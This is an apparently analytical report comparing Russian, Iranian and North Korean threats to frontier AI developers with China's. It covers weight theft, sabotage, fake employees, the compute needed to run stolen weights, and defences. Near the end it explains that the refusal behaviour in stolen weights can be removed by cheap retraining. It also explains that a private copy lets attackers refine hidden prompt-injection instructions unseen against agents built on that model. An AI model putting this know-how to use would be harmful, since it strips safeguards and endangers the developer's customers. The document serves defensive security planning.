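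The SVR's hackers would probably benefit sooner than Russian industry. With a private copy of a model, they could sort stolen files and rebuild malware without Anthropic or anyone else watching. Huxiu also describes a shift in Russian AI towards military uses. A frontier model could help engineers write a drone's software or help analysts read intercepted messages, though it is far too large to run on the drone itself.

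#### Slowing down a rival

In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. A government that believes this and can't take the lead might want to slow down the country that has it. But the United States has several frontier developers, so sabotaging one would mostly help that developer's American and Chinese competitors. Russia would have to damage several at once to delay American AI noticeably, and it would risk retaliation for each attack.

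Revenge is a more plausible motive. Ukraine targeted Russian data centres and supercomputers with drones in 2026, and Putin then signed a decree letting Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Russian commanders might decide that Western data centres are fair targets, especially if they think Ukraine's army depends on them. This is conjecture, and no public evidence suggests that they have planned such an attack.

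### Iran

Less is known publicly about Iran's AI program. In March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform, which it said would work without the global internet. That would be useful to Iran, which was largely offline for part of the 2026 war. Iran would also want a model that no foreign company could switch off.

The clearest domestic use is surveillance. UN investigators reported in 2025 that Iran was using cameras and facial recognition to identify women who broke its headscarf rules. That doesn't take a frontier model, but such a model would be more useful for reading what people write. The surveillance unit that used Claude to find opposition accounts could run a model on its own servers to read private messages from seized phones in the same way.

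Iran's armed forces could use a stolen model to analyse information about enemy forces, such as the American warships that one Iranian user researched with Claude. But they could do much of this with a free downloadable model.

Iran might gain more from hurting an AI developer than from using its model. Reports that the US military used Claude during its strikes on Iran give Iran's government a reason to treat Anthropic as an enemy, and Iran has threatened to destroy OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi. Hackers could delete a model's checkpoints or publish its weights. If they published the weights, anyone with enough chips could run the model, and the developer couldn't undo the damage by restoring a backup. Iranian personas such as Handala already publish stolen files to humiliate their victims, so leaking a model would fit their habits, although no public evidence shows that they have considered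 it.

### North Korea and the Binance theft

North Korea's hackers seek money above all. In their biggest theft, on 29 October 2026, they took roughly $6.3 billion in about 20 minutes from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea and linked the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a campaign that had already taken about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

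Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs reconstructed the theft from public transaction records. About 36 hours before the theft, the hackers withdrew small sums from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. They tested their code on a wallet about four hours before the main attack. Starting at 20:05 UTC, they emptied Binance's internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains.

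Binance first said the hackers had probably compromised a software engineer's laptop and used it to reach the systems that approve withdrawals. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the company later found "additional points of breach". The hackers' tools destroyed themselves and their traces, so the full route is still unclear. A security expert quoted by Constantin (2026) in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* says fake job interviews are a common way to reach engineers at exchanges, but nobody has shown that the hackers used one here. Experts suspect that the hackers used AI, as that article's title claims, but nobody has confirmed it.

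#### How much North Korea can keep

Some of the stolen money was in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to exchange for dollars. The issuer can block any wallet that holds them. Two issuers, Tether and Circle, froze about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes of the main theft, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody could freeze the $2.4 billion that the hackers held in those currencies.

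The frozen total later rose to more than $2.7 billion (Sinkewicz, 2026, *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto*). A court let the Justice Department seize or restrain $1.2 billion of that (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). Returning money to the victim takes longer. On 23 November, prosecutors began proceedings to recover more than $1 billion (Casiano, 2026, *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*). *Binance hack recovery* (The Korea Daily, 2026) describes $28 million as the first major recovery.

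That leaves around $3.5 billion unfrozen. On 22 November, about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), so the hackers had not yet turned most of the $3.5 billion into spendable money. Even if only half of it reaches the regime, that would be about twice the highest estimate of what North Korea's fake remote workers earned in 2024.

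#### What the theft says about North Korea's aims

Suspected North Korean hackers have stolen more than $13 billion in cryptocurrency since 2021, according to Chainalysis, an analysis company cited by Greig. Nearly half came from this one theft.

The hackers reached Binance's withdrawal system, apparently starting from an engineer's laptop, even though an exchange has every reason to guard that system. The same approach could work against a system that is allowed to read a model's weights. Copying the weights would take more work than moving cryptocurrency, though, because the weights have to leave the network as a very large file, while a cryptocurrency transfer of any size needs only a short signed message.

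North Korea's success at stealing cryptocurrency is a reason to doubt that it would try to steal an AI model. Its hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and they would have less time for such thefts if they spent months on a model that they might not be able to sell.

#### Weapons and hacking

North Korea does want AI for other purposes. Its leader, Kim Jong-un, said in October 2026 that using advanced AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026). Reddy's *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades* (2026) reports that he had called for more AI and automation in weapons factories a month earlier. North Korean researchers have worked on AI since the 1990s, on problems such as predicting air pollution and monitoring turbines,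 according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*.

A stolen frontier model could be unusually useful in North Korea, where few people can use the global internet. It would give weapons engineers a source of technical knowledge and programming help that works offline. The North Korean hacking group Kimsuky has experimented with local models, which suggests that the country's hackers also want AI that works offline.

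North Korea's hackers could want a model for money even if they never tried to sell it. The most profitable use of a stolen model might be to help steal more cryptocurrency. Finding one new flaw in a large exchange's software could bring in more than years of legitimate business.

### Do they have the computers to run a stolen model?

Whether these countries have enough chips to make use of stolen weights depends on what they want to do with the model.

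Frontier developers don't disclose the size of their models, but a hypothetical model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes. A common type of AI server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or about 1.1 terabytes in total.

Memory needed: 2 trillion × 1 byte = 2,000 gigabytes

Memory in two servers: 2 × 8 × 141 = 2,256 gigabytes

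Two servers can hold the model, with 256 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. If each parameter took two bytes, the thief would need four servers. Engineers can also compress the model to half a byte per parameter, so that it fits on one server but loses some quality.

Suppose the two servers together produce 2,000 tokens a second, or about 173 million a day. The real speed depends on the model's design and how well the engineers set it up. The table shows how many servers different uses would require at the assumed speed.

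| Use | Tokens a day | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking team with 35 AI agents, each producing 5 million tokens a day | 175 million | About 2 |
| All the Chinese-model traffic of one large Russian cloud company in early 2026 | 2.2 billion | About 26 |
| A public service with 10 million daily users, at 10,000 tokens each | 100 billion | About 1,160 |
| A training run on 100,000 chips | Not applicable | 12,500 |

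The objection therefore holds for training a successor and offering the model to the public, but not for spying and hacking, because a few dozen AI agents working day and night could do a lot for an intelligence service.

Russia almost certainly has enough chips for a small team. Yandex's largest supercomputer, built in 2021, has 199 servers with 640 gigabytes of memory each, and four of them could hold the model. The chips are old and slow, but an agency that wanted one working copy could accept that. For comparison, AsiaOne reports that a Kazakh bank is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. That order would be more than enough for the first two uses in the table, but far too small for the others.

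North Korea is harder to judge. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reports that the country smuggles in graphics processors, the kind of chip that AI runs on, for hacking and AI development. The OECD's *North Korea Uses Banned AI Hardware to Boost Crypto Theft* (2025) also describes banned Nvidia chips, but an AI system wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence. There is no good public count of these chips for either North Korea or Iran. But a smuggler would need to deliver only 16 chips, and the two servers holding them would use roughly 20 kilowatts, which a small office building can supply.

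North Korea could run a stolen model on servers abroad. Thousands of its IT workers live in China, Russia and elsewhere, according to Fortune, and could run the model there. A shell company could also rent computers from a cloud provider, a risk that the research project 38 North raised in a study covered by DatacenterDynamics, but the provider might notice the stolen file.

A thief also needs the software that runs the model. Without it, the weights are a huge list of numbers, and engineers would have to work out how the model's parts fit together. A skilled team could probably do that, but it would take time, so a careful thief would steal the code too.

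### Could a thief turn model weights into money?

**Ransom.** Hackers could threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid. They could easily prove they had the weights by sending a small piece of the file. The developer might be willing to pay a lot, but US sanctions forbid payments to North Korea, so its hackers would have to pose as ordinary criminals, as state hackers have done before.

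**Sale.** Few buyers have the chips and engineers to use a stolen frontier model. If the seller let those buyers test it over the internet, they couldn't easily tell whether the answers came from a stolen copy or from an ordinary account with the developer. They also couldn't stop the seller from selling the same file to their competitors, and the price would fall every month as newer models came out.

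Hackers could run the stolen model and charge for access. At $10 per million tokens, two servers running nonstop at the speed assumed above would bring in about $630,000 a year before costs. To match the Binance theft in one year, North Korea would need about 20,000 servers and enough customers to keep them busy.

Cryptocurrency is much easier to turn into cash than a stolen AI model. Every bitcoin is worth the same, the price is public, and there are buyers at any hour. North Korea also has a system for laundering it. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands what it steals to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that somebody freezes it. In the days after the Binance theft, the launderers or their software moved money through about 12,000 wallets, switching to a new one every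 25 seconds. No comparable market for stolen AI models is publicly known.

One advantage of stealing weights is that an AI developer has no way to disable a copy of its model on someone else's computer, whereas Tether could block stolen tokens within the hour.

### What could they get without stealing anything?

The easiest alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. The best are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest American models. Russian companies already use them heavily. Customers of MTS, a big cloud provider, used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). On Yandex's platform, Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 21.2% of all token use and DeepSeek for 13.5%. OpenAI's open-weight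 models, GPT-OSS, accounted for 7.5%, so Russian companies can use some American AI in Russia without anyone stealing it.

Open models limit how long a stolen model stays valuable. If they are six months behind the best closed models, a model stolen on its release day is worth having for about six months, until anyone can download one as good. A government that needed a year to steal it would probably be better off waiting for an open model of similar quality.

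Hackers can also pay for access to the best models through intermediaries, or use stolen keys. Buying the yearly output of the two servers in the example would cost about $630,000 at the same price of $10 per million tokens, probably less than the servers themselves, so no government would steal a model to save on fees. But the developer can see the hackers' requests, refuse some of them and close the account.

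The third option is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $200,000 at that price. The buyer would also need a decent model to start from and enough chips to train it further, though far fewer than it would take to train one from scratch. The copy will usually be weaker than the original, especially on problems that the answers didn't cover. Developers also make copying harder by hiding the model's full reasoning.

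#### What only the weights would give them

Stolen weights come without most of a developer's safeguards, because the filters that check requests and the staff who investigate suspicious accounts are separate from the model. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is in the weights, but engineers can weaken or remove it with extra training that takes far less computing power than the original training.

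People can also remove safeguards from open-weight models, so removing them from a stolen model matters most when that model can do something dangerous that no open one can, such as finding flaws in well-protected software. A hostile government has the strongest reason to steal models that the developer hasn't released, or has given only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The government can't buy reliable access to those models or download an equivalent.

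Stolen weights would also help hackers attack the developer's customers. With a private copy of the model, hackers could test millions of hidden instructions until they found some that the model reliably followed, then use them against companies whose AI agents run on that model. The developer wouldn't see the failed attempts. An open-weight model is less useful for this, since instructions that work on one model often fail on another.

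### Would they trade a stolen model?

Russia, Iran and North Korea help one another in other ways. Iran has supplied Russia with attack drones. North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to Russia since October 2024 to help it fight Ukraine, according to South Korean intelligence figures reported by AsiaOne.

Cooperation on AI seems modest. North Korea is sending AI researchers, interns and students to countries including Russia, according to Digital Watch's *North Korea turns to Russia for AI development help*. According to The Moscow Times (2025), a former South Korean diplomat pointed out that Russia can't supply the chips North Korea would need, because it depends on imports itself. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) found that North Koreans have also written AI papers with researchers in China, the United States and South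 Korea, although a UN resolution prohibits scientific cooperation with North Korea. These papers show contact between academics, but they aren't evidence that governments share stolen technology.

China's help also has limits. China tolerates North Korean workers, and Chinese criminals launder North Korea's money, but Herman Gref, the head of Russia's Sberbank, apparently returned from Beijing without a deal for China's best chips. If China is reluctant to sell Russia those chips, it may also be reluctant to share a stolen model.

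The three countries' hackers also have reason to distrust one another. British and American agencies reported in 2019 that Russia's Turla group had taken over an Iranian group's tools and servers to spy on other countries, almost certainly without the Iranians' knowledge. In 2023 Reuters reported that North Korean hackers had spent months inside a Russian missile maker's network. A country that wanted a model its partner had stolen might try to steal it rather than pay for it.

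There is no public evidence that any of these governments has traded a stolen AI model, so this paragraph is conjecture. A government would have the most reason to trade when it can't make full use of what it has stolen. North Korea is very skilled at theft but has few chips, while China has far more chips and several strong AI companies. North Korea could do little with a developer's training methods if one of its workers came across them, but a Chinese laboratory could use them in its next model, and China could pay for them with fuel or hardware.

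Weights would be a less obvious offer to China, whose own models are only months behind and whose companies can learn from American models by distillation. Russia might want them more, and it has military technology to offer in return. The seller would lose little by sharing because it would keep its own copy, but a careless buyer could reveal the theft. If a Russian company put the model into a public product, for example, the developer might recognise its model's answers and start looking for the intruder.

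## How do the three threats compare with one another and with China's?

Of the three, Russia has the most skilled spies, North Korea makes the most attempts to get into technology companies, and Iran is the most willing to do damage openly. China poses a greater threat of model theft than any of them, because it has both the hackers to steal a model and the chips and companies to use it. The table compares the three countries with China on five questions.

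| Question | Russia | Iran | North Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How skilled are its hackers? | High: they hid at SolarWinds for almost two years | Modest: they rely mostly on stolen logins and public tools | Mixed: a few expert teams and many unskilled operators | Very high: British officials face no more sophisticated hackers |
| Is it interested in AI developers? | Unclear: its spies mostly look for government secrets | Yes, as enemies: it has threatened OpenAI's planned site | Mostly for money: AI engineers have wallets and high salaries | Yes: suspected Chinese hackers emailed malware to OpenAI's staff |
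| What access has it shown? | Executives' email at Microsoft, a cloud host | Damage to Amazon's data centres, but with drones | Malware inside OpenAI, apparently by chance | An employee accused of taking AI secrets from a US company |
| Could it profit from success? | Partly: it could run a stolen model but has few chips to build on it | Mainly by publishing or destroying the model | Mainly by using the model to steal cryptocurrency | Yes: its AI companies could build on what it took |
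| What holds it back? | Fear of US retaliation, though it attacked Poland | Little in wartime | Little: it is already under heavy sanctions | Its trade with the West |

The answers about interest are the least certain because they rest on publicly known hacking. If Russian spies were already secretly reading an AI developer's email, the table's entry on Russia's interest would be the same.

The example of an accused employee in China's column comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who cite a 2025 US indictment over an alleged plan to steal AI technology. Prosecutors say a Chinese citizen uploaded proprietary files from a major American technology company, then left to start a business. The closest known equivalent for the other three countries is the case of the engineers charged with moving Google's processor secrets to Iran.

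### How governments and researchers rank them

In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, told senators that China and Russia were the "most persistent and active" threats in cyberspace. Her testimony, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), describes North Korea's program as "sophisticated and agile" and says its cryptocurrency thefts probably brought in $2 billion in 2025. She didn't rate Iran's hackers, though she described the Iranian regime as largely degraded by the war. Iranian hackers had disrupted Stryker a week earlier, so bombing had evidently not stopped them.

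The US assessment combines the judgements of all the country's intelligence agencies, which keep most of their evidence secret. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment understates cyber risks.

In its November review, Britain's NCSC described China's hacking as the most sophisticated and sustained challenge to the UK and Russia as the most audacious threat, according to Constantin (2026), *NCSC annual review*. It cited groups linked to Iran as an example of indiscriminate disruption. A year earlier, the NCSC called China "highly sophisticated and capable" and Russia "capable and irresponsible", according to The Independent. These descriptions don't rank the countries by danger, since an audacious hacker may be more or less dangerous than a sophisticated one.

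The NCSC has unusually good evidence about attacks on Britain because it is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and helped victims with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026. Newsday reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, named Russia, Iran and China as sources of the most serious attacks. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that he named the same three in June, when he said that states were probably behind about 75% of more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure.

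North Korea is missing from both of Horne's lists, perhaps because its hackers mostly go after money. Its absence should not reassure AI developers, because their highly paid programmers and heavy use of open-source code make them more like cryptocurrency exchanges than power stations.

European agencies rank China and Russia differently depending on whose networks they monitor. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, found at least 174 groups active against them or the organisations around them in 2025. The largest share of the activity it could attribute was Chinese, with Russia close behind, according to CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found Russian groups the most active across the EU as a whole in the year to June 2025. ENISA's data covers 4,875 incidents, according to EUISS's *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026). Neither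 agency's count measures how hard an attack was to carry out.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, assessed the overall cyber power of 15 countries in 2021 in seven categories, including intelligence, offensive capability and the defence of their own networks. It placed the United States alone in the top tier, China and Russia in the second tier with five other countries, and Iran and North Korea in the third. Harvard's Belfer Center ranked the cyber power of 30 countries in 2022, based on their capabilities and apparent intentions. Russia came third, after the United States and China, and Iran came tenth. North Korea wasn't in the top ten overall, but it came first for making money through hacking.

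All of these sources assess hacking in general. The US assessment discusses AI at length and calls China "the most capable competitor", but Defense One (2026) makes clear that this refers to competition in AI itself, not to who might steal from an AI company.

RAND asked experts how feasible 38 kinds of attack on AI companies would be for attackers at each level of its scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise for algorithmic secrets with 20 experts and 44 kinds of attack. Both studies define attackers by their resources, not their nationality, so judging which country could steal from an AI developer requires combining RAND's definitions with the public record of each country's operations.

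### Where each program falls on RAND's scale

The scale rates individual operations, from amateur attempts (OC1) to the top priorities of the most capable states (OC5), so each country has a range of ratings. These ranges are inferences from operations that became public.

| Country | Most operations | Best operations | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | OC2 to OC4 | OC5 | A huge workforce and a long record of espionage |
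| Russia | OC2 to OC4 | OC4, and probably OC5 for a few targets | SolarWinds, and experienced human spies |
| North Korea | OC2 to OC3 | OC4 | The Bybit and Binance thefts |
| Iran | OC2 to OC3 | OC3, possibly OC4 with help from an insider | Damaging attacks by fairly simple methods |

The size of China's hacking workforce is the hardest to estimate. RAND cites a remark by a former FBI director that implies China has more than 175,000 hackers. Most of them can't have the rare expertise that an OC5 operation requires, but China needs only a thousand who have it.

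#### Does Russia belong at the top?

The methods used in Russia's best-known espionage operation, SolarWinds, look like OC4, but its staff may have been large enough for OC5. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2021 that at least 1,000 engineers had probably worked on it, but that was Microsoft's own estimate. A large staff also isn't enough for OC5, which requires expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The war in Ukraine also occupies many of Russia's hackers, so one could reasonably rate Russia no higher than OC4.

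There are two further reasons to rate Russia higher. The best-resourced state attacks rarely become public, so the lack of clear OC5 operations is only weak evidence that Russia can't carry them out. OC5 operations can also combine hacking with bribed employees, intercepted communications and physical break-ins, and Russia's intelligence services have decades of practice at these. One of RAND's examples of a bribed insider is Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow on and off for about two decades.

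Russia can therefore probably mount a handful of OC5 operations, but it's much less clear that it would use one against an AI developer. The developer would have to matter more to Russia than, say, NATO's war plans. Russia also wouldn't need an OC5 operation at present. Security reviews reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, so an OC4 operation would have a good chance against either. The dispute will matter more once developers have to choose between building defences for level 4 and for level 5.

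#### Are North Korea's best teams better than its rank?

General indexes of cyber power greatly understate North Korea's threat to AI developers. Its low rank partly reflects things that don't matter to a thief, such as influence over international rules or how well a country defends its own networks. The Belfer Center ranks North Korea first for financial hacking, and that ranking is a better guide to the teams an AI developer might face.

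The Binance theft is the strongest evidence of North Korean OC4 capability, because the hackers got into a heavily guarded system and erased many of their traces. Nobody outside North Korea knows how many people took part or how long they prepared, so the hackers could have been an exceptionally good OC3 team. OC4 seems more likely because the same campaign had also robbed Bybit.

North Korea can afford such operations. RAND cites an estimate that the country spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking. At RAND's upper budget of $10 million each, that would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations. A single OC5 operation could cost up to $1 billion, more than the whole program costs in a year. The unfrozen money from Binance would cover that three times over if North Korea could spend it. But North Korea can't quickly buy expertise that is years ahead of public knowledge.

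#### Why Iran is lower

RAND's scale measures what an attacker puts into an operation, not the damage that results, so the disruption at Stryker doesn't move Iran up the scale. The newly identified group's use of previously unseen control software against Israeli organisations suggests that Iran has some stronger teams. But no publicly known Iranian operation compares with SolarWinds or Binance, and an Iranian team would probably need an insider to get through level 3 defences.

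### Four views of which threat matters most

#### Russia is the most capable thief after China

The SVR is good at getting into suppliers and cloud accounts, which is probably how a thief would reach model weights. It also showed at SolarWinds that it can wait, as a spy would need to do to copy several terabytes unnoticed.

Attackers' skill matters more as defences improve. RAND's experts judged that eight of the 38 kinds of attack were probably infeasible for attackers at OC3 or below but feasible for stronger ones. If a developer blocks all the easier kinds, most Iranian and North Korean teams have no feasible attack left, whereas Russia can still use those eight.

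This view is weakest on motive. There is no public sign that Russia has ordered its spies to steal a model, and its shortage of chips would limit what it could do with one.

#### North Korea is the likeliest to get in

North Korean hackers have already run code inside OpenAI, and North Korean workers keep getting jobs at technology companies. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single attempt, but RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. No other country is known to approach as many programmers as North Korea does.

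North Korea has also made one of the most expensive kinds of espionage pay for itself, because the victim pays the planted worker a salary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that planting a trained agent as an employee is costly but highly effective.

Gaining access to an AI developer does not necessarily lead to the theft of its model weights, however. A contractor who maintains a website may never have access to the weights, and a hacker who finds a cryptocurrency wallet on an engineer's laptop may empty it and search for nothing else.

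#### Iran is the likeliest to cause open damage

In 2026, Iran attacked an American company's computers, damaged American-owned data centres and threatened a site connected to OpenAI. It also wants people to know about its attacks. Russia has more experience of sabotage, but it has carried out most of it in and around Ukraine, and it has more to fear from an open attack on an American company.

This view depends heavily on relations between the United States and Iran. If the two countries avoid further fighting, Iran's hackers may go back to spying on officials and dissidents. Most frontier developers' computers are also in the United States, far beyond the range of Iran's drones.

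#### All three matter less than China for theft of weights

China could steal a model about as well as Russia could and make far better use of it. China's AI companies have the engineers to analyze the model and many more chips to run it on than Russia's do. China's hackers have also shown more interest in AI research than any other country's.

The best argument against this view is that China may not need the weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation gets around the defences that protect the weights. It also saves Chinese companies' scarce computing power, since American servers produce the training data. But distillation doesn't work on unreleased models, so those would still be worth stealing.

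#### Where the views part

These views are partly compatible because they concern different kinds of harm. The first two conflict most directly. Deciding between them would require knowing how far North Korean intruders get once they are inside and whether Russia has put AI developers on its list of targets, and neither fact is public. The answer also depends on the company's defences. North Korea has the advantage against a company with careless contractors and unpatched laptops, but loses much of it if the company reaches level 4.

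The fourth view depends on how useful a stolen model is to a country with few chips. Russia and North Korea are nearly as great a threat as China if a hacking team could do serious harm with a private copy running on two servers, but China is a far greater threat if the main danger is that a rival builds a better model.

It also assumes that North Korea wouldn't sell what it stole to China. Gabbard's testimony suggests such a deal would be hard to arrange. She said the four countries cooperate selectively, and that Iran had expected support from the other three in its recent wars and received little or none.

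### Likelihood multiplied by loss

One way to compare such different threats is to multiply the chance of each event in a year by what it would cost:

Expected loss = likelihood × loss

The likelihoods below and the $2 billion loss from theft are invented to illustrate the method. The $250 million loss from sabotage is close to the earlier estimate for a training run that takes a month to rebuild. The network that used 80 Americans' identities cost the companies it defrauded roughly $80,000 each in wages and clean-up. The table uses $1 million for fraud because an AI developer pays higher salaries and might also face a ransom demand.

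| Event at one developer | Loss | Russia | Iran | North Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | $2 billion | 1% → $20 million | 0.1% → $2 million | 0.5% → $10 million | 3% → $60 million |
| Sabotage of a training run | $250 million | 0.5% → $1.25 million | 2% → $5 million | 0.2% → $0.5 million | 0.2% → $0.5 million |
| Fraud by a fake employee | $1 million | 1% → $10,000 | 1% → $10,000 | 30% → $300,000 | 1% → $10,000 |
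| Total | | $21.3 million | $7.0 million | $10.8 million | $60.5 million |

In the table, China ranks first for theft, Iran for sabotage and North Korea for fraud. Russia never ranks first, but its total is higher than Iran's or North Korea's because it ranks second for the two most expensive events.

Changing the guesses can change the order of the totals. If losing the weights cost less than about $420 million, perhaps because an open model of similar quality was about to appear, Iran's total would be higher than Russia's. If North Korea's chance of stealing the weights were slightly above 1% instead of 0.5%, its total would also be higher than Russia's. That difference is well within the uncertainty, so Russia's rank above North Korea is not very reliable.

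The table also assumes that a theft causes the same loss whoever commits it. For the developer, a stolen copy of its model in China might be worse than one in North Korea, because Chinese companies could use it to compete. A copy that Iran published might be worst of all. Much of the harm could also fall on other people, such as the victims of hackers who use the stolen model, and the developer's accounts wouldn't include their losses.

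Expected loss is a poor guide to how a security team will spend its time. With these numbers, the team would expect to hire a North Korean impostor about once every three years, but would expect even China to steal the weights only about once every 33 years.

### Which protections work against all three?

Many of the same defences work against hackers from different countries, because those hackers often start in the same ways. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations, including attacks by criminals as well as states, began with a flaw in a system exposed to the internet, phishing, misuse of a real account, or a remote-access service. The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study judged that tricked employees and misconfigured systems were useful to attackers at every level.

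| Protection | Against Russia | Against Iran | Against North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login, with device codes and app passwords turned off | Device-code attacks | Fake login pages | Reuse of stolen passwords |
| Narrow permissions, and a second person's approval for dangerous changes | Forgotten applications that can open mailboxes | Mass wiping by one administrator | Malicious settings files, and impostors who browse the code |
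| Limits on what outside software and suppliers can reach | Another SolarWinds | Break-ins through IT contractors | Poisoned packages |
| Records that administrators can't erase | Spies who stay for months | False claims of stolen data | Employees who copy whole repositories |
| Backups that no ordinary account can delete | Wipers | Wipers | Ransomware |

North Korea's hackers want money, but they have also disrupted their victims, so backups are useful against them. The WannaCry ransomware, which EUISS lists among the major state attacks, locked computers in British hospitals in 2017.

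The protections specific to Russia are the most expensive. A developer has to guard the certificate that signs its logins, keep its power and cooling controls off other networks, and search for intruders who have done nothing noticeable yet. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals that leak from computers. Some of their experts with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these physical measures were necessary or worth the money, but most of those from intelligence thought them essential against states. The physical measures would also help against China, but they would do little against Iran or North Korea, which are unlikely to eavesdrop through the windows of a San Francisco laboratory.

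Against Iran, a developer mainly needs to recover quickly. It should have some laptops that its device-management service can't erase, and it should keep copies on another continent of anything it runs in the Gulf. It also needs someone who can determine within hours whether a public claim of theft is true. These measures cost little compared with a month of lost work.

The North Korean threat calls for checks on people. A developer should verify that the person it interviewed is the one doing the work, require its staffing agencies to do the same, and give engineers a disposable machine for running strangers' code. If an impostor gets through anyway, dividing research into compartments limits their access to one area. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest compulsory holidays and job rotation, since problems often come to light when the usual person is away.

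A developer could introduce most of the shared protections, and those against Iran and North Korea, within months. Secure buildings and staff vetting take much longer, so a company that expects to need level 4 has to begin before it has any evidence that Russia or China is targeting its models.
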